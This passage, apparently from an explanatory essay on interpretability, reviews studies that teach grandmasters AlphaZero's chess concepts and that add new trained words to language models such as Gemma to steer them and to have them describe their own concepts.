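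This is modest evidence. The p-values are barely below the usual 0.05 threshold, and they come from ten overlapping splits of the same data, so the result is probably less certain than they imply. The researchers also started with concepts they knew to be in conflict, so they showed that filling a known gap lowers the score, but not that a high score would lead anyone to an unknown concept. A high score only identifies a dictionary entry, which someone still has to interpret.

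In these tasks, people already had the missing concept and only needed to add it to the list. A side channel could also have restored the missing information, but the explanation would not have included that information. If no human concept fits the dictionary entry, people have to learn a new one.

### Teaching a network's concept to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for machine-only concepts because people have studied it for centuries and programs play it far better than people do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Even so, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts.

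*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method for looking for concepts that people didn't have.

1. **Choose positions.** They take positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, prefer different moves. Concepts that explain the difference probably emerged late in training.
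2. **Extract a direction.** AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers record the network's activations along the continuation it chose (z⁺) and along several worse ones (z⁻). They then look for a direction v, with as few large entries as possible, whose value is at least as high along the chosen continuation at every step t:

$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

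3. **Keep what another network can learn.** They collect more positions that fit v and find an early version of AlphaZero that seldom picks the final version's move in them. They train this student on some of the positions and test it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. **Keep what is new.** They check whether v is easier to reconstruct from the activations that AlphaZero's games produce than from those that human games produce. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

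For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared a student trained on a concept's positions with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on the concept's positions helped much more, which suggests that they have something learnable in common. The novelty test is less direct, because a player may know an idea that seldom appears in recorded games.

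The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved about four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

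| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, but a score of 7 out of 15 makes it 9. Overall, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

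In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made it possible to give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

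The scoring suits the purpose of explanation because it measures whether people get better at predicting the network. The main weakness is the lack of a control group for the grandmasters. The experiment with AI students included a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Some of the gain may come from learning to expect surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think top players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for surprising moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

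It is also unclear how new the concepts are. The grandmasters described some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural", but provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas. The novelty seems to lie in how AlphaZero combines such ideas and when it uses them. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in words but warn that their description may not capture it fully, so the grandmaster may have learned something that nobody can yet fully describe.

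### Coining a word for a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose a way to add new words to a language model's vocabulary. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before any other processing. The researchers create a new token and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word isn't in the prompt.

The training data consist of prompts that contain the new word, each with a response that fits its intended meaning and one that doesn't. Let Δ₊ be the amount by which the new embedding has raised the log probability of the fitting response, and Δ₋ the same for the other response. A later version of the method minimises

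$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{+}-\Delta_{-})\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_{+}\big)$$

where σ is the same function as in a linear probe and β sets how strongly the changes count. The first term rewards the embedding for favouring the fitting response over the other one, and the second for making the fitting response more likely than it was originally.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim first used the method to give Google's Gemma model a better grasp of human concepts. When they asked for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, none of the original model's responses to their test questions were the right length. When they replaced "ensure" with a new word in "ensure that the response is…", many more responses were the right length.

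Another new word stood for diversity. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9 and measured how many tries it needed to find a randomly chosen number. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

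The researchers intended a third word to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. When the new word replaced "good" in prompts, requests for an "extremely good" response produced an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". Gemma refused a request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, and it had often given refusals its lowest scores. These results reveal something about Gemma's standards, but the difference in scores is small, and the researchers didn't test whether using the word helped people predict the model better.

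### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a newer Gemma model to explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They then replaced each word in the prompt with the model's own description of it, to see whether the description had the same effect. They scored each version by

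$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{original model's score}}{\text{training data's score} - \text{original model's score}}$$

| What the prompt contained | Average gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description based on the model's answers | 83% |
| The best single synonym the model offered | 39% |
| The first synonym it offered | 25% |

Some of the synonyms would surprise a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "single-sentence". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, the same request cut the median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. In the overlap picture, this use of "lack" would fall outside the human circle, although a person might guess that "a lack answer" has something missing.

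A description can have the right effect without being accurate. The long description for "wrong answer" closed 127% of the gap, more than the new word itself. But it was an instruction to write random words or strings of characters and perhaps refuse to engage. Such responses would count as wrong, though the word's training examples were incorrect answers, not the gibberish a reader of the description would expect.

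Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with ordinary instructions in Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain English instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to young children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Using both new words together closed only 23.4% of the gap for child-friendliness, which is evidence against new words combining as easily as "house" and "boat". Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations, particularly when they trained the words on more kinds of prompt.

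These results suggest that long descriptions suffice, but only for concepts that people already have. The researchers had used English instructions to generate the training examples, so English could express what they wanted. A harder case was a word for responses that a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% for examples in the prompt. People can define this concept but can't tell whether it applies by reading a response, so a new word seems most useful here. It let the researchers request such responses, though they still couldn't recognize one themselves.

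### Concepts that people may not be able to learn

Some concepts may be too complex to teach. An earlier version of the chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a concept of gaining space on the board while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in another puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples. AlphaZero gave less weight to the king's safety than people do, and it can defend complicated positions that a person would sensibly avoid. A player who learned to recognize such a plan might still not calculate well enough to use it.

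The selection process also favoured concepts that were easy to learn, because it kept only those that another version of AlphaZero could pick up from examples. People may not be able to learn every concept that a similar network can, so we can't infer from the gains what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

We also can't learn much about ordinary users from the results with four grandmasters. These players rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and Schut and colleagues chose them because they expected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts. The teaching method relied on the players' ability to find the pattern in a few examples, and the researchers suggest that other people may need different methods.

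*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes, but doesn't test, combining new words with conversation. Its example is an imagined chess model that introduces a concept under a name such as "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability. The player could ask why another move fails, which the grandmasters in the study couldn't do. Kim and colleagues worry that lay people in particular will otherwise fall behind.

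Learning a new concept takes time, even with good teaching, and most people who receive an explanation don't have that time. A hospital might train a few radiologists to recognize a concept that a network uses to read X-rays, and they could then check whether the network applies it sensibly. Naming the concept to a patient without that training would explain nothing, so the patient would have to trust the radiologists.
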